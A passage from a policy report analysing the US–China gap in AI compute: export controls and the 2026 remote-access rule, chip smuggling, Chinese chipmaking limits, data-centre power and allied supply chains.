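All of this supports the common argument that developers with less compute can approach the frontier but can't pass it. Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, and copying a method requires someone else to discover it first. A follower can invent a more efficient design itself, but once the design is public, the leader can use it on ten times as many chips. Anthropic similarly argues that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but can't replace it.

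The argument is strong, but it doesn't always hold. A follower can distil from several teacher models with different strengths, then use reinforcement learning to surpass them all. It can also put the compute it saves by copying into its own research.

The best counter-argument is that developers with fewer chips often make original advances. A company with plenty of memory has little reason to test whether it can run attention from solid-state drives. DeepSeek cut the attention cache by 93% from its previous model in V2, released in May 2024, and trained V3 in 8-bit arithmetic when few others had done so at that scale. OpenAI's pretraining stalled for about two years even though it had far more chips.

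To match the leader through algorithms alone, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need algorithms ten times as efficient. If algorithms generally become three times as efficient each year, the follower's research would have to be about two years ahead. ByteDance has a quarter of the average leading American developer's compute, so it would need to be about 15 months ahead. These estimates assume that an advance only reduces the compute that existing methods need. A discovery that made a new kind of capability possible could put a follower ahead sooner, at least for some tasks.

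Chinese developers have made original discoveries, but no Chinese model has led Epoch's overall index since 2023. DeepSeek's best-known advances made models cheaper to train and run. Its R1 model was a major achievement in reasoning, but OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier.

A follower would have a better chance of passing the leader if it kept its discoveries secret, and Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private. But secrecy would also keep these laboratories from using one another's work. Z.ai could use DeepSeek's sparse attention only because DeepSeek had published it.

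## Whether the compute gap can be maintained

Good methods let a developer do more with its chips, but it still has to get them. Roughly half of the compute that Chinese developers use seems to come from smuggled or rented chips, so the United States could widen the gap quickly by cutting off both. By 2030, though, the gap will depend just as much on how many AI chips China can make, and the United States can slow that production but can't control it.

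### Four ways to get chips

Chinese developers can import chips legally, buy smuggled ones, rent chips in other countries, or buy from Chinese makers. The estimates below cover different dates and use different units, so they give only a rough picture.

| Source of compute | Latest estimate |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | About 1.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including Chinese-made chips; H200 imports since then are uncertain |
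| Smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), and perhaps 1.4 million by late 2026 |
| Remote access | About a third as much compute as China has at home, in late 2026 |
| Chinese-made chips | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei in 2026 |

The 1.3 million figure is China's 2 million H100-equivalents minus Isabel Juniewicz's median estimate for smuggling. It covers Huawei's chips and the Nvidia chips that were legal when China bought them. Outsiders can't directly count the H200s that Nvidia has sold to China since January 2026, because American law keeps the details of export licences confidential.

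If smuggled chips are a third of the compute inside China, and rented chips add an amount equal to another third of it, smuggled and rented chips together make up half of the compute Chinese developers can use. With Juniewicz's low and high figures for smuggling, that combined share would be a little under 40% or about two-thirds.

The estimate for Huawei comes from Feith, who cites it to argue for tighter controls. Even the top of that range is less than half the compute ByteDance already has.

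### How the controls left room for renting

The October 2022 controls required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China. In November 2023 the United States tightened the performance limits and extended the licence requirement to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). A Chinese company could no longer avoid the rules by buying the chips through a Singapore subsidiary.

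But a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a restricted chip in Malaysia could legally rent the same chip from a data centre there. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, concluded that they didn't cover computing capacity supplied over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Huge Malaysian data centres became a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, stresses that this was mostly a system the US government had chosen.

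Washington then changed course several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but took a long time to replace it. Companies were unsure which parts of the older guidance still applied. BIS didn't confirm until 31 May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

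Meanwhile the administration had made direct sales easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse a licence to sell China a chip as good as the H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption in January with case-by-case review. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and BIS also wants a list of remote users in China and seven other places. Sales are subject to a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by Introl, which installs data-centre hardware.

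At about the same time, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict remote access.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

A new BIS rule closed much of the rental route on 19 November 2026. Rhodium Group calls it the bureau's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term and notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has its chips needs a licence before it starts serving these companies on that scale. Centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days (until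 17 February 2027) to get one. The rule is not a complete ban, because the bureau will review applications case by case.

Compute counts as "significant" above 12 million units of *total processing performance*, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s.

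A limit of 750 H100s is very low for training. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly three times as many chips, 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. A developer with 750 H100s could repeat V3's final run in about five months, but would need about 50 years for a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's.

Chinese developers can't avoid the limit just by dividing a training run among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres whose networks let them work as one. But a company can run a finished model for its users from many separate sites, each with a few hundred chips, so the rule probably restricts training more than inference.

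The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed, may be another loophole. ByteDance runs recommender systems and also trains frontier models, and the same chips can often do both. Enforcing the exemption will require knowing what the chips are used for as well as who is renting them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies don't need these licences if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

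All this could still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. But the market seems to have reacted already. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Rental prices move for many reasons, so the fall is only weak evidence of lost Chinese demand.

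### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

Export controls can be slow to enforce, as the best-known case shows. In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips, on suspicion that it had sent restricted chips to buyers in China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

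BIS put Megaspeed on its export blacklist only on 23 November 2026, along with six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. American companies now need a licence to deal with any of the seven, and BIS will probably refuse to grant one, as Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all relevant laws.

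Part of the delay may have been political. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted the listing. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Nvidia's board reinstated him hours before BIS announced the blacklisting, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

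If the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows about sixfold in two years, so a smuggler who stays in business that long can move far more compute at the end than at the start. But the same growth means late enforcement can still have a large effect, because about 60% of the compute in use at the end of any year arrived during that year. Chips already in China will stay there, but they will soon be a small part of what a competitive developer needs.

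Congress has considered the Chip Security Act, a bill from March 2026 that would put tracking technology into exported chips, according to the newsletter AI Central. Tracking could show that a chip had left the data centre that bought it, but it wouldn't by itself show who was renting a chip that had stayed there.

### Why China can't yet replace foreign chips

China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, can make advanced chips, but slowly and at a high cost, partly because it lacks the best lithography machines. These machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands hasn't allowed it to sell them to China. SMIC has to use older machines and expose the finest layers of each chip several times, which takes longer and creates more defects.

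SMIC therefore has a low *yield*, the share of the chips on a silicon wafer that work. Asia Society's *America’s Technology Siege Is Working* reports that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40–50% more than the equivalent at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and has about a third of the yield. If the extra cost is per wafer, each working chip costs more than four times as much. SMIC would also need about three times as many wafers to make the same number of chips, and therefore far more of the tools that are hard for it to buy.

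High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. An AI processor is little use without this memory, so a shortage can limit the number of finished chips even when SMIC makes enough processors.

Chinese chip designers have also used factories abroad. The November rule makes this harder. A foreign factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, and it now has fewer ways to do so when the designer or its parent company is in China.

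### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. The comparison therefore counts a chip in Virginia for both countries if a Chinese company rents it, and omits American companies' chips in Europe.

In the *transactional* scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies keep renting American compute, but only through the large American cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. In the *robust enforcement* scenario, the United States blocks chip smuggling and unregulated remote access and ends H200 sales to China. The gap in 2027 is then 12 times instead of 6. This roughly matches the estimates for smuggled and rented chips. If those chips supply half of Chinese developers' compute, losing them would double the gap.

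By 2030 the results also depend on how quickly China expands its own production:

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

It is easier to see what drives these results by turning the ratios upside down. With robust enforcement and slow Chinese growth, Chinese firms would have about 6% as much compute as the United States. Fast growth in Chinese production would raise this to 20%, and so would the transactional policy. With both, it would be 33%. So a deal on foreign chips and a successful expansion of Chinese chipmaking are each worth about the same to China, roughly 14% of the American total. (This assumes that the American total is the same in every case.)

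Under the transactional policy, though, much of China's share of the compute would sit in data centres that American companies run. Washington could cut off China's access to those in a crisis, but China would keep the chips it made itself.

Chinese production would have to grow very fast to reach 14% of the US total by the end of 2030. The United States had about 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that doubled every year, which is slower than the recent rate, it would reach about 350 million by the end of 2030, and 14% of that would be about 24 million B300-equivalents. Starting from 160,000 in 2026, Chinese makers would have to more than triple their output every year for four years. Faster chips would provide some of that growth, and Huawei isn't the only Chinese maker. But with a third of TSMC's yield and not enough memory, slow growth looks more likely.

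The gap also depends on how quickly the United States adds compute. CSIS describes export controls as "just one half of a paired strategy", the other half being a huge expansion of compute by the United States and its partners. If American data centres grow more slowly than Rhodium Group assumes, the gap will be smaller whatever the policy towards China.

### What a wider gap would do to Chinese models

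The effect on models would be smaller than the effect on compute. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the formula for model lag gives about 5 months for a threefold compute gap, 8 months for a fivefold gap and 14 months for a 17-fold gap. The smallest and largest gaps in Rhodium Group's outcomes for 2030 therefore differ by about 9 months of model lag. However, the loss of compute would more directly hurt China's ability to run models for large numbers of users.

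The expectations of Moonshot, a Chinese developer, suggest an effect of similar size. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that it expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each new model were still as advanced for its release date as before, doubling the interval would make Moonshot's newest model three months older on average, and up to six months older just before the next release. The loss would probably be larger, because Moonshot would also have less compute for each model.

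The new restrictions may affect Z.ai sooner. One of the same sources said they could delay its GLM-5.5, which is already late, from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These are private forecasts from unnamed people, and Chinese companies may want to convince Washington that the rule is harmful, or investors that it isn't. But the forecasts fit the other evidence about how much computing power Chinese developers rent. They also count against the claim that efficient engineering has made American chips unnecessary, since Moonshot is one of the best Chinese laboratories at efficient design.

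### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The main objection to tighter controls is that they push China to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls gave the United States time, but argues that they also produced a parallel system of Chinese technology beyond American influence. Jensen Huang's commercial version of this argument is that selling chips to China earns money for American companies and keeps Chinese developers dependent on them.

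Supporters of controls reply that Beijing would pursue self-reliance anyway, and the timing supports them. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips. Rhodium Group also describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips even now that Washington has offered to sell some. If Chinese officials are reluctant to depend on H200s that their companies can buy legally, offering more is unlikely to make them give up on Huawei.

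But the reply is more convincing for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. The government can pay for factories, but developers decide which chips to write software for, and few would choose a slower chip with worse software if they could get Nvidia's. MiniMax designed M4 around the limits of Huawei's hardware because it was short of compute. Work like this makes Huawei's chips more useful to later customers, so the controls have probably sped up this part of China's progress toward self-reliance.

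Some export controls have increased demand for Chinese companies' chips, but limits on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory make those chips harder to produce. So far the limits on supply seem to matter more, because even the highest estimate Feith cites for Huawei's output in 2026 is less than a fortieth of its American rivals' output. This could change if China learned to make these machines and memory itself.

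Rhodium Group's figures suggest how large the backlash would have to be to cancel the benefit of strict enforcement by 2030. If Chinese output grew slowly under a transactional policy but quickly under strict enforcement, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a much larger lead in 2027, and if the backlash were any smaller, it would leave the United States further ahead in 2030 as well. The objection is therefore strongest for people who expect the contest to last well into the 2030s, when a larger Chinese industry might be selling chips to the rest of the world.

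The argument about lost revenue is weaker while demand for AI chips exceeds supply, because Nvidia can usually sell the chips it can't sell to China to another buyer. The B300's rental price fell only 7% in the weeks around the new rule, which suggests that other customers can take up most of what Chinese companies give up. If the building boom ended, losing the Chinese market would cost American chip makers much more.

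Chinese dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if Chinese companies are willing to stay dependent, and frequent changes in American policy discourage that. AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from each reversal since 2025 that the United States could take access away, restore it and take it away again. By the time Washington loosened the H200 rules in January 2026, Beijing had already committed money to alternatives.

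Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing favour. China would then keep getting some American compute, but could never rely on that supply enough to stop building its own.

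## Electricity, efficient chips and allied data centres

China has more than enough electricity for every AI chip it can make or buy. American companies can get far more chips, but they often wait years for a grid connection. With enough chips, China could use its plentiful power to make up for much of their inefficiency, but it has too few. America's allies could ease the American power shortage by hosting data centres, but so far they have done much more for the American lead by making chips, memory and chipmaking tools.

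### How electricity becomes compute

The useful compute of a data centre depends on how much power it has and how much work it gets out of each watt:

useful compute = (facility power ÷ overhead) × performance per watt × utilisation

*Overhead* is the power entering the site divided by the power that reaches the computers. Engineers call this ratio power usage effectiveness, and cooling is usually the main reason it exceeds 1. With an overhead of 1.2, a 120-megawatt site has 100 megawatts left for computing. *Performance per watt* is the computation the equipment delivers for each unit of electrical power. *Utilisation* is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that developers get in practice, perhaps 40% in a large training run.

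Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* argues that power limits every data centre, so the work done per watt determines what the owner earns. Nvidia gains if customers accept this, because its chips do well on that measure. The argument holds for a company that has a fixed supply of power and can buy as many chips as it likes, but a company that can't get enough chips cares more about how much each chip can do.

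Smaller transistors generally use less energy per operation, and China is well behind in making them. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, SMIC struggles to get beyond a 7-nanometre process, while TSMC and Samsung are moving most of their capacity to 2 nanometres and below. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026) that only large clusters could overcome the limits of Chinese chipmaking. These links also use power. In Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 2025 system, four of the 16 racks hold only network switches, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*.

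### One gigawatt of Nvidia and one of Huawei

Suppose two companies each build a 1-gigawatt data centre, which needs about the output of a nuclear power plant. One installs Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and the other Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinets. Both sites draw 1.2 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, so the computers at each site get 833 megawatts.

Nvidia rates a rack of 72 chips at 1,260 petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s) in 8-bit arithmetic. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, puts the rack's power draw at roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts. At the midpoint of 210 kilowatts, the rack delivers 6 petaflop/s per kilowatt. Huawei rates a cabinet of 64 chips at 58.8 petaflop/s and about 100 kilowatts, or 0.59 petaflop/s per kilowatt. Multiplying each per-kilowatt figure by 833,000 kilowatts gives the speeds in the table.

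| In a 1-gigawatt site | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Huawei Atlas 950 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 286,000 | 533,000 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 8-bit speed (exaflop/s) | 5,000 | 490 | 10 to 1 |
| 16-bit speed (exaflop/s) | 1,140 | 260 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth (petabytes a second) | 5,560 | 2,130 | 2.6 to 1 |

At 40% utilisation, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about five days at the Nvidia site and eight weeks at the Huawei site. Huawei's less mature software would probably lower its utilisation and make the run even longer. Per gigawatt, Huawei's equipment can do about a tenth as much 8-bit training as Nvidia's. It is much closer in memory bandwidth, so it can do nearly two-fifths as much inference when that depends on memory.

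The power figures are the weakest part of this comparison. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips and 700 exaflop/s, which would raise the 8-bit ratio to 14 to 1. But that allows only 180 kilowatts per rack for all of the site's power use, less than 2CRSi expects the rack alone to draw, so Nvidia's design is either optimistic or runs the chips below full power. Huawei's 100 kilowatts may be too high, because Huawei gives the same figure for the cabinet's power supply. If the cabinet drew 60 kilowatts, the ratio would fall to 6 to 1.

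Much of the American stock of AI chips is also older than Vera Rubin. Nvidia's previous system, the GB300, delivers 5 petaflop/s per chip and uses about 2.12 kilowatts, including a share of the cooling, according to SemiAnalysis. A gigawatt of GB300 chips would have about five times the 8-bit speed of the Huawei site.

The efficiency gap seems to have grown. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found that Nvidia's GB200 did 2.6 times as much computation per watt as Huawei's system. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* put the figure at 2.3. The newer systems differ by a factor of 4.4 in 16-bit arithmetic.

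On paper, Huawei's new system, the Atlas 950, does less 16-bit work per watt than its old one, CloudMatrix. CloudMatrix delivers 300 petaflop/s for about 560 kilowatts, or 0.54 petaflop/s per kilowatt, against 0.31 for the Atlas 950. The new chips' main improvement is support for fast 8-bit arithmetic. Their successor, the Ascend 960, should be more efficient. Huawei plans to release the first version in early 2027, and a 4,096-chip system will deliver 8 exaflop/s, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That is about twice as fast per chip as the 950, so performance per watt would roughly double if each chip drew no more power.

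### How far Chinese electricity goes

Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice what it projects for the United States. Existing coal plants could supply much of this. China has recently added about 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year, and most plants run well under half the time.

Rhodium Group accounts for less efficient Chinese chips by dividing the 280 gigawatts by 2.5, the efficiency gap it found between CloudMatrix and the GB200. The result is equivalent to about 110 gigawatts powering Nvidia chips, and the group concludes that China would have ample energy to match American compute.

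This depends on the gap staying at a factor of 2.5. If the ratios for the newest systems still held in 2030, 280 gigawatts of Huawei equipment would match about 28 gigawatts of Nvidia's in 8-bit speed, 64 in 16-bit speed and 108 in memory bandwidth. Rhodium Group's figure is therefore about right for inference limited by memory bandwidth, but much too favourable to Huawei for 8-bit training.

However, China would run out of chips long before it ran out of power. Using 280 gigawatts would take about 150 million of Huawei's current chips. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 Chinese factories could make enough processors for 1.2 million Ascend chips in the worst case and just over 6 million in the best, before allowing for the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Six million chips would use about 11 gigawatts, and four years of production at that rate would use about 45 gigawatts, less than a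 sixth of the available power.

Huawei has installed much less so far. In September 2026 it said more than 1,000 of its 910C systems were in place. If each is a CloudMatrix 384, a thousand of them draw a little over half a gigawatt. The same month Huawei shelved a global launch of its AI chips because it couldn't meet demand in China, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

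Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run. In a model that researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published in June 2026, an American AI data centre spends less than 5% of its revenue on electricity. At American electricity prices, a Chinese operator that used five times as much power for the same work would spend up to a quarter of the same revenue on it. That is a serious cost, but a company with no better chips could bear it. Customers in countries with little spare power have more reason to refuse inefficient chips, and Rhodium Group expects Chinese chips to be hard to sell there.

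### Why American data centres wait

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), focuses on *time to power*, the time between a data centre's approval and chips running in it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company's biggest problem is power, not a glut of compute.

The American grid is large, with about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, but it grows slowly. In 2023 a new power source took an average of five years to connect, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Buyers of large transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, wait more than two years on average and sometimes five. Local opposition to data centres is growing too, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones.

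Many developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, usually with gas turbines. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses turbines with a combined capacity of about 460 megawatts. On-site power can save a year or more, but it costs more than grid power and is hard to scale up to several gigawatts. Turbines are also scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, is sold out through 2028.

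A more flexible grid could supply many more data centres. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those centres cut their demand 1% of the time. Epoch AI expects AI data centres worldwide to use a little over 100 gigawatts by 2030. So there may be enough generating capacity for most of the new centres, though not always where developers want it. In Texas, the grid operator connects generators before it finishes upgrading the transmission lines, then limits their output when the lines are full. Connecting a project there takes two to three years, compared with a typical five to seven elsewhere in the country.

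### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. The centre operates for 12 years and uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, which the owner replaces every four years. They averaged two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which it uses on-site gas in the meantime.

In the United States the centre is worth about $10 billion, and the model puts these prices on various setbacks:

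| Setback | Cost over the centre's lifetime |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| A hot climate instead of Finland's | $60 million |

Electricity prices make a fairly small difference because electricity costs much less than chips and other computing equipment. This equipment accounts for about 80% of the cost of building a data centre, and its price is similar everywhere. A company should therefore pay double for electricity if that gets its chips running a year sooner.

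The cost of delay comes mostly from the discount rate, which is how much the model reduces the value of money for each year it arrives late. The researchers used about 6%. At that rate, postponing $10 billion by a year costs $566 million, almost exactly the model's figure. An investor who wanted a 10% return would lose about $900 million. The calculation also omits what an AI developer loses if a rival trains its next model first, so a delay probably costs a frontier laboratory more than $550 million.

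### Which countries are most attractive

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranks first in the model, followed by the United States, Finland, Canada and India. Germany ranks last. The order largely follows time to power, which is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

Modest changes in how long projects take would alter the ranking. The United States would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer, and would overtake the UAE if they took nine months less. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster.

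Speed explains only part of the UAE's advantage. Its centre is worth 3.5% more than the American one, but a two-month head start adds only about 1% at the model's rate. Lower taxes or other costs probably account for much of the rest.

The ranking is also fragile, because the model assumes that operators can charge the same price everywhere. The researchers found that cloud prices in January 2026 were within 10% of each other in most of the countries, but 23% higher in South Korea. A 5% increase in revenue raises the centre's value by 8.5%, so a 23% premium would raise it by nearly 40%. If South Korean operators could keep that premium, South Korea would probably come first despite its slow construction. The researchers acknowledge that the country may be more competitive than the model suggests, but warn that the prices are only for inference and could change.

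The timelines are uncertain too. For American sites, the researchers found averages of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these to 18 and 30, partly because queues were getting longer and the sample favoured unusually fast projects. They had less evidence for other countries. Their figure of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India rests mainly on two projects by one company, Colt.

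Revenue is the largest uncertainty. The model starts with a price of $10 an hour for each chip, but in November 2026 a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, rented for about $7 an hour. A lower price would reduce the centre's value wherever it was built, so price matters more to the decision to build than to the choice of location.

### What allies supply

America's allies contribute to its lead in compute mainly through the chip supply chain. According to Rhodium Group, Taiwan's TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much capacity to make chips below 7 nanometres as Huawei and SMIC have at 7 nanometres. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Dutch and Japanese companies make chipmaking tools that American companies don't. Without these countries, Nvidia could still design its chips, but American companies couldn't make nearly as many of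 them.

Allied toolmakers also earn a lot of money in China, where foreign companies still supply about three-quarters of the market for chipmaking equipment. Congress has been considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Allies thus cooperate on tools partly by choice and partly in response to American pressure.

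Allies can also offer places to build data centres. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and cool air, and Australia has sunshine. The United States generates less than half as much electricity as China, but adding its large allies narrows the gap, and adding India as well puts the group well ahead of China. Japan and South Korea can make more of the transformers and other equipment that the American grid is short of.

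Allied customers and investors would help to pay for this. Many countries have privacy laws that require some data to stay within their borders, so cloud companies need local data centres to serve those markets. Investors could also contribute more. Norway's state investment fund, for example, is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

Even together, these countries depend on China for materials. Rhodium Group reports that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. China also controls about 79% of germanium production, and germanium is used in the optical fibre that connects AI chips. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open.

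### What governments have announced and what companies have built

The main American effort to organise these countries is Pax Silica, a State Department partnership on AI supply chains. Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing its supporters to more than 20, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The department committed $50 million in foreign aid and announced a system for moving AI hardware quickly through Panama. In August it launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

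In December the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco. The plans included a $250 million fund, but it wasn't clear how Washington would finance or oversee it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on data centres in 2026, or $250 million roughly every three hours. Pax Silica may help to remove trade barriers, but it isn't paying for much of the data centre construction.

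The American AI Exports Program organises groups of American companies to sell complete AI packages to foreign governments, with diplomatic and financial support from the US government. Rhodium Group thinks the United States has a good opportunity here because no other country can currently supply AI compute abroad on a large scale.

The largest allied projects by far are in the Persian Gulf. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a plan to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). If the chips were Nvidia GB300s, a year's imports would need about 1 gigawatt, so the campus would take around five years to fill even if it received all of them. Saudi Arabia signed deals worth more than $80 billion. These figures are targets and commitments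 rather than working data centres.

The United States has moved faster than the European Union in building large AI data centres. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December. Also in June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, a plan for up to five data centres with about 100,000 chips each. By June 2026, nobody had started building one. All five together would hold about 500,000 chips, as many as the UAE plans to import each year.

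As of June 2026, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined seemed to have less compute than a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. The Carnegie researchers found no large AI sites in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Companies have announced almost 20 gigawatts of data centres in India since 2025, but India will reach that total only if all of them go ahead. Japan has a more modest plan for a national AI centre with 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which would use about 70 megawatts if built to Nvidia's own design.

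### Whether pooling preserves the lead

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, but that a coalition of them could outcompete everyone else. They are clearly right about chipmaking, since the United States already depends on such a coalition.

Shared data centres have made much less difference. On 2025 figures, adding every other country's compute to the American total would raise it from about 5.4 times China's to 6.1 times. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, that increase would add less than a month to Chinese models' lag behind American ones.

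Allied sites could matter more by 2030. If they let American companies run 50% more compute than they could at home, the lag would grow by about two and a half months. The companies could also run 50% more AI workers, which would probably be the larger benefit.

The case for hosting chips abroad assumes that electricity limits total computing power. If American companies are short of chips instead, each chip sent to France leaves one fewer for Texas. Both shortages exist at present, and which is worse varies from month to month. Hosting abroad adds the most when chips would otherwise sit in a warehouse for lack of power.

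How the foreign data centres are used also matters. Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* considers it unlikely that companies will soon train many models abroad, because of data laws and copyright lawsuits. It expects Saudi Arabia to use its Nvidia chips mostly for its own models and for inference. American chips abroad may even run Chinese models. Such compute earns Nvidia money but does not necessarily help American laboratories stay ahead.

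A country that hosts another country's data centres can also gain power over it. The Carnegie researchers compare a group of countries with a large share of the world's AI compute to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They suggest that even a single-digit percentage share would give the hosts leverage if they could credibly threaten to switch it off. Compute in another country therefore counts fully towards the American lead only while that country's government cooperates.

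### War in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran struck two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. The Iranian military has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the UAE. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle building materials, and it may make skilled engineers harder to hire.

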